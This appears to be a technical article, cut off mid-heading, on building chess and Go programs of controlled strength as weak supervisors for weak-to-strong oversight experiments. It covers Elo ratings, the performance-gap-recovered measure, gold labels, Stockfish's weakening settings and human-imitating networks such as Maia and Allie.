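# Building supervisors of graded strength from chess and Go models

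## What a graded-strength supervisor is and why games are used to build one

A graded-strength supervisor is a game-playing program whose strength an experimenter can set and measure, and whose moves, scores or choices are used to train or check a stronger program. The idea comes from research on AI oversight, the problem of keeping control of AI systems whose work people can no longer fully judge. Developers now steer their systems largely by having people rate the outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably declare safe to run. The paper proposes studying the problem in advance by using a weak model in place of the human and a stronger model in place of the future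 system.

Such an experiment requires varying the gap in strength between the supervisor and the stronger model, because the question is how supervision fails as the gap grows, and one pair gives only one data point. The experimenter also has to know the right answers to distinguish a model that corrected its supervisor's mistakes from one that copied them. Chess and Go meet both requirements fairly well. Match results measure how strong players are, and programs far stronger than humans provide near-correct answers for almost any position.

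### What a chess engine computes

A chess engine takes a position and returns a move, usually with an evaluation of the position. Most engines search, meaning they examine future moves and replies before choosing. The documentation of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, describes a basic search that tries each of the engine's moves, then each reply, down to some depth counted in half-moves. The engine evaluates the positions at the ends of these lines and chooses the move with the best outcome against the opponent's best replies. Then it repeats the search one half-move deeper. The starting position has 20 legal moves, and a full search stalls at a depth of 8 or perhaps 10 even on a machine that evaluates millions of positions per second. Stockfish gets much deeper by discarding most branches early and examining others only shallowly. At high depths it considers about 1.5 moves per half-move,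 so it sometimes misses short checkmates that a full search would find.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) instead follows the design of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and has a large neural network with two main outputs (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*). The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the value output estimates the result of the game. Many papers call these the policy network and the value network, even where the two share most of their parameters. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search follows the moves that the policy favours, takes a value estimate at the end of each line and uses it to update the values of the moves that led there. Leela can also play without search, choosing either the most probable move or the move that leads to the position with the best value.

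By tradition engines report evaluations in pawns, or in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. The unit is awkward for grading mistakes. Losing 300 centipawns in an equal position is a major blunder, as the chess website Lichess points out, while the same loss in a game already won makes almost no difference. Researchers therefore convert centipawns into a chance of winning. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the formula from Lichess:

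win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An equal position converts to 50%, and a position 300 centipawns behind converts to about 25%. Going from 1,000 centipawns ahead to 700 ahead lowers the figure by less than 5 percentage points. A move's win-probability loss is the drop it causes on this scale. Current versions of Stockfish use a different conversion, in which a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning outright against an equally strong engine, with draws counted separately. The Lichess formula converts one pawn to 59%. Figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same conversion.

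### Elo ratings and the capability gap

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system. It predicts match results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, a lead of 400 points about 91%, and a lead of 800 points about 99%. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, use a lookup table that differs slightly at the upper end, with 92% at 400 points and a full 100% for anything above 735.

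The formula follows from a simple model of competition in which every player has a positive strength γ and A's expected score against B is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) gives the Elo rating as this strength on a logarithmic scale, 400 × log10(γ). Rewriting the expected score in terms of ratings produces the formula above. Every 400 points of difference therefore multiply the odds by ten, and two steps of 200 points, at roughly 3.2 to 1 each, predict the same result as one step of 400. This is convenient for building a strength ladder, a set of players ordered by measured strength. Adding a constant to all the ratings changes no prediction, so a rating has meaning only within a pool of opponents, and the experimenter must fix at least one player's rating to anchor the rest.

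An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is higher than the chance of winning when draws are possible. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, analysed 7.7 million tournament games. When a player rated 2500 had White against a player rated 2300, White won 69.3% of the time, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%. That is a score of 78%, close to the 76% that the formula predicts for a 200-point lead. The formula also does not account for who moves first. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, put the advantage of the white pieces at about 35 points among strong human players and 39 among engines, so a fair match gives each player White equally often. Berg also found that human underdogs scored somewhat better than the formula predicts and engine underdogs somewhat worse, a discrepancy that matters more for engine experiments.

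The capability gap between a supervisor and a stronger player is the difference in their ratings. In a tournament reported by Ruoss and colleagues, the Leela network was rated 2292 when it played from its policy output alone and 2858 when it used 400 steps of search per move. This gap of 566 points comes entirely from search, and the formula predicts a score of about 96% for the stronger player. An experimenter can also measure the gap as a difference in accuracy on a fixed set of positions, which is often more useful when the supervisor labels positions and never plays a game.

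### Supervisor, student and performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues worked with three models, and later studies have largely kept their design. The supervisor is the weaker model, whose output serves as training data. The student is the stronger model that learns from this output. To find out how well the student could have done, the experimenter trains a second copy of it on gold labels, answers that the experiment treats as the truth. In chess these come from a much stronger engine or from a table of solved endgames. The copy's result is the ceiling. All three models then take the same test, and the performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

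PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor finds the correct move in 45% of positions, the student in 60%, and the copy trained on gold labels in 75%. The student has gained 15 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 50%. The PGR is zero if the student imitates its supervisor perfectly, errors included, and negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

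The measure becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling, because dividing by such a small gap magnifies chance differences between test runs. If there is no gap, the measure is undefined. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested one pair of language models on 25 datasets and set four aside because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly.

Some papers use a similar formula with a different starting point. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures recovery from the untrained student's score, which was zero in its chess experiments. One student solved 37.0% of test puzzles after learning from a supervisor that solved 28.5%, and the student's ceiling was 52.9%. The paper reports a recovery of 69.9%, but the PGR is about 35% because PGR counts only improvement beyond the supervisor's score.

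### Why two sizes of language model give a less controlled gap

Most experiments of this kind, including those of Burns and colleagues, pair a small language model with a large one as the weak and strong models. Size is easy to look up but is a poor guide to ability at a given task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues defined weak and strong by size alone and used the smallest model from each of two families as supervisors. The 1-billion-parameter supervisor solved 28.5% of chess puzzles and the 0.6-billion-parameter one solved 6.9%, a larger gap than their sizes would suggest. Performance also rose unevenly with size within one family. Among students trained on gold labels, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters added 13 percentage points, while going from 4 to 14 billion added fewer than 4.

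General measures of ability have a related weakness because they may not reflect skill at a particular task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also used Elo differences to express how far an overseer lags behind the system it oversees, but they distinguished general ability from skill at the task. In their model, task skill stays flat until general ability passes a threshold, then rises, then levels off once further ability no longer improves performance. Two models can therefore differ widely in general ability and be equally skilled at the task. The researchers measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences between chatbots, which they acknowledged is an imperfect proxy.

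Burns and colleagues raised a different concern. The strong model's pretraining text contains a lot of competent human work, so weak labels may only have to bring out an ability the model picked up from people. They expected this to make their results look better than they would for a superhuman system, whose best abilities might never have appeared in any text. They also warned that a small model's errors may differ in kind from a human supervisor's. A game-playing network gives the experimenter more control over both problems, because the experimenter can choose every game in the training data and can use more than one method to make the supervisor weak.

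The players come from three sources. Some are strong engines that the experimenter weakens, for instance by cutting their search short. Others are networks that imitate people, such as Maia, which *Maia-2* (2024) describes as learning to predict a human's next move rather than to win. The rest are networks that play without search, such as Leela's policy output on its own. The experimenter still has to measure each player's strength, because a label can be well off. *ChessArena* (2025) puts the version named Maia-1100 at a rating of about 1600 on online chess platforms.

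### Gold labels and their limits

Under perfect play, every legal chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but for most positions nobody knows which. According to lecture slides from the University of Alberta (2024), chess and Go openings and middle games are too complicated for perfect play, which is available only in special endgames. In chess, these are positions with up to seven pieces, for which tablebases list the true result and the moves that secure it. In Go, they are endgame puzzles with a particular mathematical structure. Unlike a tablebase, an engine can handle any position, but *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that it does not guarantee the true result or the moves that secure it.

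Tablebases make it possible to measure how often engines err. Sadmine and colleagues tested Stockfish and Leela on endgames of three to five pieces and counted every move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Using their networks without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. A small amount of search reduced the errors considerably in the four endgames where they tried it. Error rates this low hardly matter when the supervisor gets half the answers wrong, but they matter more near the top of a strength ladder, where the supervisor's own mistakes may be about as rare as those of the engine that grades it. These rates apply only to small endgames, and the rate in a crowded middle game is unknown.

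Where no tablebase exists, we can still find some of an engine's errors by checking whether its evaluations contradict each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board should not change the evaluation. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish also has blind spots, because it neglects some branches of its search. On Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed position in which White can force checkmate, *Chess AI* (2021) found that Stockfish 14 at first evaluated Black as almost three pawns ahead. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the mate takes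 30 half-moves, and the engine detected it only after reaching a nominal depth of 37.

Computing time sets another limit. Ruoss and colleagues labelled about 15 billion moves by giving Stockfish 16 just 50 milliseconds for each. In their tournament, this labeller had a rating of 2711. Leela with search was rated almost 150 points higher, so the labels would be doubtful ground truth for a student of that strength. The same Stockfish version reached 2935 when given 1.5 seconds for the whole position, about the same total time as the labeller spent on all the moves in a position.

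Even with a perfect engine, several moves can tie for best. Ruoss and colleagues gave every move that leads to a forced mate a winning chance of 100%, however long the mate takes, and where moves tied for best they picked one arbitrarily. A supervisor that plays one of the others gets no credit for it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues met a similar problem with Lichess puzzles. When their filter trusted a move that the puzzle's answer key marked wrong, Stockfish often scored that move above the official solution. Some of their students beat the ceiling, with recoveries of up to 110%, but faulty gold labels explain little of that. Restoring the official answers changed under 5% of the labels and lowered their largest student's score only from 44.1% to 43.6%, still above its ceiling of 39.9%. They concluded that most of the gain came from the filter's choice of puzzles. Scoring by win-probability loss,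 or accepting any move within a small margin of the best, removes most of the penalty for choosing a different good move, though both methods still depend on the engine's evaluation of each move.

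## Weakening a strong engine to a chosen level

The quickest way to make a supervisor is to weaken a strong engine. Stockfish has two settings for this: Skill Level, which runs from 0 to 20 (full strength), and UCI_Elo, which takes a target rating between 1320 and 3190. (UCI, the Universal Chess Interface, is the text protocol that other programs use to control an engine.) According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, UCI_Elo has an effect only when UCI_LimitStrength is on, and it then overrides Skill Level. If UCI_LimitStrength is off, the engine plays at full strength unless Skill Level has been lowered.

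### From a rating to a move

Stockfish converts the rating into a Skill Level, usually a fractional one. The Stockfish source code from 2026 first places the rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

e = (UCI_Elo − 1320) / (3190 − 1320)

It then computes

level = 37.2473e³ − 40.8525e² + 22.2943e − 0.311438

and restricts the result to the range from 0 to 19. Ratings of 1500, 2000, 2500 and 3000 become levels of about 1.5, 4.2, 6.8 and 13.8.

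During the search the engine scores at least four candidate moves, or all the legal moves if there are fewer than four. It chooses among them when it completes a search to a depth of 1 plus the level rounded down, which is depth 5 for a rating of 2000. The search continues until the time is up, but the engine still plays the move it chose at that depth. Extra thinking time therefore has little effect at a low setting. It can still affect later moves through the hash table, which stores results for positions already searched, because the shallow search for the next move can reuse results from a longer search. An experimenter who wants independent labels for separate positions should clear the table before each one with the ucinewgame command.

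The choice among the candidates depends on a number that the Stockfish code calls weakness:

W = 120 − 2 × level

Each candidate receives a bonus:

bonus = (W × (best score − own score) + spread × r) / 128

The spread is the difference between the best and worst candidates' scores, capped at one pawn, and r is a random whole number from 0 to ⌊W⌋ − 1. The first term is fixed and offsets most of the gap between a move's score and the best score. The engine draws the random second term separately for each candidate, including the best. It then plays the move with the highest total of score and bonus.

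In this example, the rating is 2000, W is about 111.6, and the four candidates have the scores below. The scores are in the engine's internal units, in which a difference of 80 is worth less than a pawn.

| Move | Score | Fixed part of bonus | Score plus fixed part | Chance of being played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 32% |
| B | 45 | 13.1 | 58.1 | 29% |
| C | 20 | 34.9 | 54.9 | 23% |
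| D | −20 | 69.8 | 49.8 | 16% |

The fixed part reduces A's lead over D from 80 to about 10. The random part then adds between 0 and 69 to each move's score. If r is 20 for A, 30 for B, 90 for C and 40 for D, the totals are 72, 76, 111 and 74, and the engine plays C. Even at the highest rating setting, 3190, it would play A only about half the time if the search returned these same scores. Over the whole rating range, W falls only from 120 to 83, while the depth at which the engine chooses rises from 1 to 19. Much of the difference between settings must therefore come from how well the engine scores its candidates.

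The rule produces small errors in quiet positions, where the four best moves are nearly equal, and large ones where only one move is good. Suppose one move recaptures a piece and the other three candidates each leave the engine three pawns worse off. At a rating of 2000, the formula makes the engine miss the recapture about 31% of the time, which few people of that strength would do. At level 0, the engine can choose a candidate that its own search places almost 15 pawns behind the best, though this takes very unlucky random draws. The largest possible deficit is about 6.7 pawns at a rating of 2000 and about 1.8 at 3190.

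The random number generator takes its starting value from the computer's clock, so the same supervisor can give different answers to the same position on different runs. An experimenter has to store every label or change the code to use a fixed starting value.

### Why small differences in the setting may do nothing

Skill Levels were originally whole numbers. VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207*, introduced fractional levels, which the engine handled by randomly rounding up or down to a whole level. At the time, level 11 was about 143 Elo points stronger than level 10, and in VandeVondele's tests level 10.5 was 68 points stronger than level 10. Later, xefoci7612 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211031-2143*, removed the random rounding as unnecessary.

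In the current code, the fraction affects only W, while the depth changes only at whole levels. The engine chooses its move at depth 5 for every rating from 1954 to 2196, and W falls only from 112 to 110 over that range. Four supervisors set to 2000, 2050, 2100 and 2150 should therefore play almost identically, even though their ratings are evenly spaced. Whole Skill Levels are a better basis for distinct grades because each has its own depth. The gaps in strength between them still have to be measured in matches, since tests in 2026 found that the nominal gaps between settings did not match the real ones.

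### How well the 2019 ratings fitted

VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, calibrated the first version of UCI_Elo in a tournament between Stockfish at 17 settings and two other engines, goldfish 1.13 and sungorus 1.4. Each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. VandeVondele anchored the ratings by setting goldfish at 2000, roughly its rating on CCRL, a public rating list for chess engines.

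| UCI_Elo setting | Observed rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2837 | 2792 | ±51 |
| 2745 | 2739 | ±49 |
| 2654 | 2666 | ±49 |
| 2562 | 2605 | ±39 |
| 2471 | 2515 | ±38 |
| 2380 | 2366 | ±35 |
| 2289 | 2290 | ±28 |
| 2197 | 2201 | ±30 |
| 2106 | 2104 | ±25 |
| 2014 | 2031 | ±30 |
| 1923 | 1929 | ±31 |
| 1831 | 1829 | ±42 |
| 1740 | 1738 | ±43 |
| 1649 | 1625 | ±42 |
| 1558 | 1522 | ±50 |
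| 1467 | 1471 | ±51 |
| 1375 | 1407 | ±52 |

The settings fit the observed ratings well. Fifteen of the 17 agreed within the error bars, although VandeVondele wrote that all of them did; at 2471 and 2562 the engine was slightly too strong. The link to ratings outside the tournament is less certain, and VandeVondele called the anchoring "a bit weak". Goldfish and sungorus were about 200 points apart in the tournament but 300 points apart on the public CCRL list. If Stockfish's settings were compressed in the same way, a nominal gap of 200 points would correspond to 300 on CCRL.

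The developers have since replaced this scale. The current formula comes from games between Stockfish at various skill levels and several versions of another engine, Stash, at 120 seconds plus 1 second per move. The scale is again anchored to CCRL, so a setting of 1500 refers to engines rated 1500 on that list, not to people with that rating. The lower limit is simply the strength of Skill Level 0, according to a reply in the discussion *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?*, which dates from before the limit became 1320. Some modified versions of Stockfish go lower, which is useful for beginners. Costalba (2015) noted in *Dev Builds » 20150129-2135* that level 0 was still too strong for many of them.

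The strength of a Skill Level also changes as the engine improves. In *Stockfish 13 crushed and other 1500 elo engines*, Vanthoor (2021) found that Stockfish 11 and later versions were much stronger than Stockfish 10 at the same level. A supervisor's description therefore needs to include the version number as well as the setting and the time control.

Another reason to record it is a fault that the developers fixed in July 2026. The code for choosing a weaker move assumed that the engine had sorted its candidates by score. With tablebases loaded, Stockfish sorts them by tablebase result in positions that the tables cover, so the spread in the formula could become negative. Macůrek (2026) explained in *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* that the calculation then overflowed and the code chose no candidate. The engine crashed or returned either no move or an illegal one. The fault affected both UCI_Elo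 and Skill Level, in the very endgames where an experimenter can check a supervisor against exact answers. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, predates the fix, and Stockfish 19 is the first major release after it. With an older version, the experimenter can avoid the fault by not giving the weakened player tablebases, which would in any case give it perfect knowledge of those endgames.

### Other ways to weaken an engine

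Stockfish's built-in settings both reduce the search and distort the choice of move. Other methods change one thing and leave more of the engine intact.

| Method | What varies | What stays intact | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | How many half-moves ahead the engine searches | Evaluation network, choice of the best-scoring move | Tactics that lie beyond the search |
| Node limit | How many positions it searches | The same | Missed tactics, especially in complicated positions |
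| Time limit | How long it searches | The same | As with a node limit, but dependent on the computer |
| Random legal moves | The share of random moves | Full strength on every other move | Blunders of any size, unrelated to difficulty |
| Weaker evaluation network | The quality of the evaluation | The search procedure | Misjudgements that recur in similar positions |

**Depth.** A depth limit is easy to set and covers a wide range of strength. Stockfish's *Useful data* lists matches between the engine at one depth and the same engine one half-move shallower. Depth 2 beat depth 1 by 170 Elo points, depth 8 beat depth 7 by 191, and depth 18 beat depth 17 by only 52. The gaps from depth 1 to depth 18 add up to about 1,950 points, two thirds of them below depth 10. A direct match between depths 1 and 18 could give a different figure, but the individual gaps show where supervisors one half-move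 apart can differ widely in strength.

A given search depth means different things in different engine versions, because newer ones discard more branches. From the opening position, Stockfish 9 searches 27,933 positions to reach depth 10, while Stockfish 18 searches only 4,835 and is not weaker for it. Kominek, in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, estimated that Stockfish 17.1 at depth 10 plays about as well as Stockfish 1.9.1 at depth 21. The work needed to reach a given depth also varies between positions. Kominek found that fixed-depth searches sometimes get stuck and search a very large number of positions for one move, which is a nuisance when labelling a large dataset.

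**Nodes and time.** A node is a position the engine visits during its search. A node limit makes the engine do roughly the same amount of work on every position. In Kominek's matches, Stockfish 17.1 at depth 10 was level with the same version at 8,192 nodes per move. Depth 11 was 8 points weaker than 16,384 nodes, and depth 12 was 34 points weaker than 32,768. At this strength, searching one half-move deeper helps about as much as doubling the nodes, or a little less.

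Node limits make a single-threaded search reproducible across machines because they depend on the number of positions searched rather than on time. Given the same version, network, position and hash-table contents, the engine visits the same positions in the same order and stops at the same point, however long that takes. A search with several threads is not reproducible in this way, because the threads share results and their relative timing varies. Stockfish does not stop at exactly the requested number because it checks the count only at intervals, but those intervals also depend on the count rather than the clock.

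Under a time limit, the number of nodes an engine searches depends on the processor, the software build and what other programs are running. Some recent Intel processors combine fast and slow cores, and Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the operating system may put the engine on a slow one, so a supervisor's strength can change even on the same computer. In one Stockfish test, switching off an optimization cut the search speed by 46% and cost about 68 Elo points in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, which is enough to blur the difference between neighbouring strength levels. Similarly, anyone who repeats the time-limited labelling of Ruoss and colleagues on a faster computer gets a stronger labeller.

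For full games, Stockfish's nodestime option replaces the clock with a budget of nodes. In *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, chesskobra and Schmidt describe a similar solution, which restricts a set of tests to engines that cap their nodes per second, so that each engine plays at the same level on different systems.

None of these limits can make Stockfish arbitrarily weak, because the engine always completes a search to depth 1 before a node or time limit takes effect, and it still has its full evaluation network. The limits are more useful for setting high strengths than UCI_Elo, whose scale stops at 3190, well below the unrestricted engine's strength.

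**Random legal moves.** On each turn, a program plays a random legal move with a chosen probability p and the engine's own move otherwise. Varying p can produce any strength between the full engine and a purely random player. A fixed random seed makes the sequence of moves repeatable if the engine runs under a node limit. Setting p also controls label accuracy closely. With p at 30% and 30 legal moves, the supervisor gives the engine's choice 71% of the time, 70% from the engine's own moves and 1% from random moves that happen to match.

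The errors are unlike those of a player with limited ability. The supervisor may find a deep sacrifice on one move and leave its queen to be taken on the next, and it is as likely to err in a simple position as in a hard one. Low values of p also make the games uneven. At 5%, a player makes two random moves on average in a 40-move game, but in about 13% of games it makes none and plays at full strength, so its rating is an average over games of very different quality. The larger problem for an oversight experiment is that the supervisor's mistakes do not cluster in kinds of position it understands poorly, as a human overseer's might.

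**Older versions and weaker networks.** An older release is a weaker supervisor with no artificial handicap, but the available releases span a narrow range of strength, far above human level. In games of 5 seconds plus 0.05 seconds per move, Stockfish 15 was 555 to 661 points stronger than Stockfish 7, depending on the set of openings. The gap between releases also shrinks with more thinking time. Computer Chess Index (2026) puts Stockfish 18 ahead of Stockfish 9 by 470 points at its shortest time control and 268 at its longest.

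A new release usually changes both the search and the evaluation. To vary only the evaluation, an experimenter can keep the same version of the engine and load a different network through the EvalFile option, provided that the network has the architecture that version expects. If a network overrates a certain kind of attack, the supervisor will tend to misjudge such positions consistently, and searching deeper removes only some of the mistakes. For example, Stockfish 16.1 added a smaller second network for quickly evaluating positions that one side was easily winning. Version 19 dropped it, and according to the release notes, this made the engine stronger in positions where the small network had underperformed.

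Experimenters can combine these methods, but the settings may interfere with each other. For example, level 6 of the Lichess computer opponents combines Skill Level 11 with a maximum depth of 8 and a limit of 400 milliseconds, according to the blog post *Stockfish level and its rating*. Under the standard Stockfish rule, Skill Level 11 would choose its move at depth 12. The search never gets that deep, so the engine chooses from the scores it has when it stops. Levels 1 to 5 share a maximum depth of 5 but differ in both skill and time, so a match between two of them measures the gap in strength without showing which setting caused it.

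## Imitating human players at a chosen rating

A weakened engine can have the same rating as a club player and still make very different moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured the difference by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions where the program's top move is the one the human played. They tested Stockfish at every depth limit from 1 to 15 on games between people rated 1100 to 1900, and it matched only 33% to 41% of the moves. At every depth it matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the deepest searches best matched players at almost every level. Cutting the depth therefore makes Stockfish weaker without making its moves more like a weak player's, so a supervisor whose mistakes should resemble a person's has to learn from people's games.

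### How a network learns to imitate

The training games usually come from Lichess, which publishes its games with both players' ratings and the time left on their clocks. The experimenter sorts the games by rating, removes moves that are weak evidence of skill, and trains a model to predict each remaining move from the position and, in most designs, the players' ratings.

The network gives a probability to every possible move, and training lowers the average of

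loss = −log p(move played | position, rating)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the network gave the human's move a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gave 5%. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies with which players of that rating choose each move. If an opponent attacks a bishop, and half of players rated 1500 retreat it, 30% exchange it and 20% overlook the threat, the ideal network would output those same percentages. The loss does not depend on whether a move is good, so the network learns common mistakes along with common good moves.

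To play, the program runs the network once, discards illegal moves and chooses from the rest. It normally does no search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small Monte Carlo tree search to their networks, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### From nine networks to one

Maia is a set of nine chess networks for ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each network was trained on 12 million games in which both players came from the same 100-point band, and each was best at predicting the moves of players close to its own band. The 1100 network did best on players in the 1200 band, matching 50.8% of their moves, and the 1900 network did best on its own band, matching 52.9%. The 1900 network matched only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100. Stockfish and Leela showed no such peak. One version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

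The nine networks provide a ready-made range of playing strengths, but because they were trained separately, their moves in a single position can vary erratically with rating. *Maia-2* gives the example of a checkmate in one move, from a puzzle rated 1500, that the 1100 network found and the 1700 network missed.

Maia-2 (2024) replaces Maia's nine networks with one that takes ratings as input, a method called skill conditioning. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to above 2000, and learns a vector for each. The vectors for the player and the opponent influence which features of the position the later layers attend to. The training set had 169 million games, with extra weight on games between players of different strength, which Maia had left out. In the checkmate puzzle, the probability of the right move rose steadily from 22% at the 1100 setting to 45% at 1900. The probability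 rose steadily like this in 27% of test positions, compared with 1% for Maia, so in most positions a higher setting still does not always make the right move more likely.

Changing the player's rating changed Maia-2's move in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%. Two supervisors from opposite ends of its rating range will therefore agree on nearly four positions out of five. To see much difference between them, an experimenter needs a large set of positions or a set chosen because the supervisors disagree on it. A low setting also does not necessarily remove the network's chess knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found many chess concepts still encoded in Maia-2 at its lowest settings.

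*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which treats a chess game the way a language model treats text. Each move is a token, and the network predicts the next one from all the moves so far. It has 355 million parameters and was trained on 91 million games. It also predicts how long a person would think and who will win. The network receives the rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000.

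Allie can also search, using its own move probabilities and its own estimates of the result, all learned from human games. The number of simulated lines is

N = ⌊c × t⌋

where t is the predicted human thinking time and c is a constant. A position in which people would think for ten seconds gets about five times as much search as one in which they would think for two. The researchers set c so that the average was 50 lines per move.

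Maia-3, described by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, drops the search and changes the network. It represents the 64 squares of the board as 64 tokens, and its attention layers adapt to the way squares relate in the given position, for instance along the lines on which pieces move. It borrows Allie's treatment of ratings but with wider endpoints. For a rating k, the network receives the vector

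e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

The vectors e_weak and e_strong are learned during training and represent ratings of 0 and 5000. A rating of 1500 gives γ = 0.7, so the input is 70% e_weak and 30% e_strong. A rating of 2500 gives an equal mixture. The network receives one mixed vector for each player.

The formula accepts any rating, so an experimenter can place supervisors as close together as desired, but equal steps in k may not produce equal steps in strength. Human ratings run from roughly 500 to 3000, and a setting outside that range requires the network to extrapolate. Maia-2 used categories because people's play does not change in proportion to their rating. Interpolation still allows such irregular changes, because only the input varies linearly and later layers can respond to it non-linearly.

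### Accuracy on a shared test set

Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, and Monroe and colleagues used the same positions for Maia-3. Each player has about three to eight minutes for all moves in a blitz game, and about eight to fifteen in a rapid game. The comparison used whichever of Maia's nine networks was closest to the player's rating.

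| Model | Rating input | Training games | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | Continuous | Blitz | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | Continuous | Blitz | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Allie with adaptive search | Continuous | Blitz | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | Continuous | Blitz | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | Continuous | Blitz | 5 million | 55.4% |
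| Maia-2 | 11 categories | Rapid | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia | Nine networks | Blitz and slower | 92 million in total | 51.6% |

The margin of error is 0.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI did not design to play chess, reached 53.7%, ahead of both older Maia models.

The test conditions favour Allie and Maia-3, which learned from blitz games across the whole range of ratings. Maia-2 learned from rapid games and puts everyone above 2000 into one category, and Maia has no network above 1900. Maia may also have been tested without the previous moves as input. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave it the previous 12 half-moves, which raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as using only the current position. If they ran it that way, the 51.6% for Maia is too low. On the older Maia test positions, averaged over three groups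 of players, Maia-2 scored 53.3% and the best single Maia network scored 51.4%.

No model can predict close to 100% of moves, because people of the same rating play different moves, and the same person may play differently on another day. In the bishop example, a network that knows the exact frequencies and always names the retreat is right half the time. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy seems to level off at about 50% for weaker players, whose moves are simple but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves take more skill to predict, and larger networks improved accuracy most for these players. Maia-3 beat earlier models without search by up to 5 percentage points on very strong players. A score of 50% may therefore be close to the limit for beginners but would be poor for masters.

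Accuracy also ignores every move below the top one. A network that ranks the human's move second, with a probability of 40%, scores the same as one that gives it no probability at all. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, depends on how much probability the network gives the human's move. A perplexity of 4 means that the network is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 had a perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best Maia network, a clearer improvement than the difference in accuracy. Perplexity is the better measure when the supervisor will sample its moves from the network's probabilities.

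### Why accuracy is not playing strength

Zhang and colleagues had Maia and several versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. In the versions of Allie below, the rating setting matched the opponent's rating. The last two columns give each program's performance rating against opponents rated about 1100 and about 2500.

| Program | Accuracy | Against 1100 | Against 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
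| Maia | 51.6% | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with fixed search | 55.9% | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 55.9% | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest opponents, Maia and Allie without search performed equally well, although Allie was 4 percentage points more accurate at predicting human moves. The two versions of Allie with search were equally accurate, but their strength differed by 210 rating points. Adaptive search added almost 400 rating points to Allie's strength but only 0.2 percentage points to its accuracy.

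Most moves in a game are routine, and a few decide the result. In a game of 40 moves, one blunder lowers a program's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it can lose the game. Zhang and colleagues observed that the versions without search lost pieces in ways that strong players do not.

Without search, raising Allie's setting from about 1100 to about 2500 raised its performance by only 1,000 points, so the steps of a strength ladder built this way would be smaller than the settings imply, mostly at the top. Allie without search was fairly evenly matched with people rated below 2100 but scored only 11% against those above 2400. Across the whole range, its performance differed from its opponents' ratings by an average of 127 points, compared with 49 points for adaptive search. An imitator without search is thus a reasonable model of a club player's results, but a supervisor meant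 to perform like a master probably needs some search.

### Choices that change the supervisor

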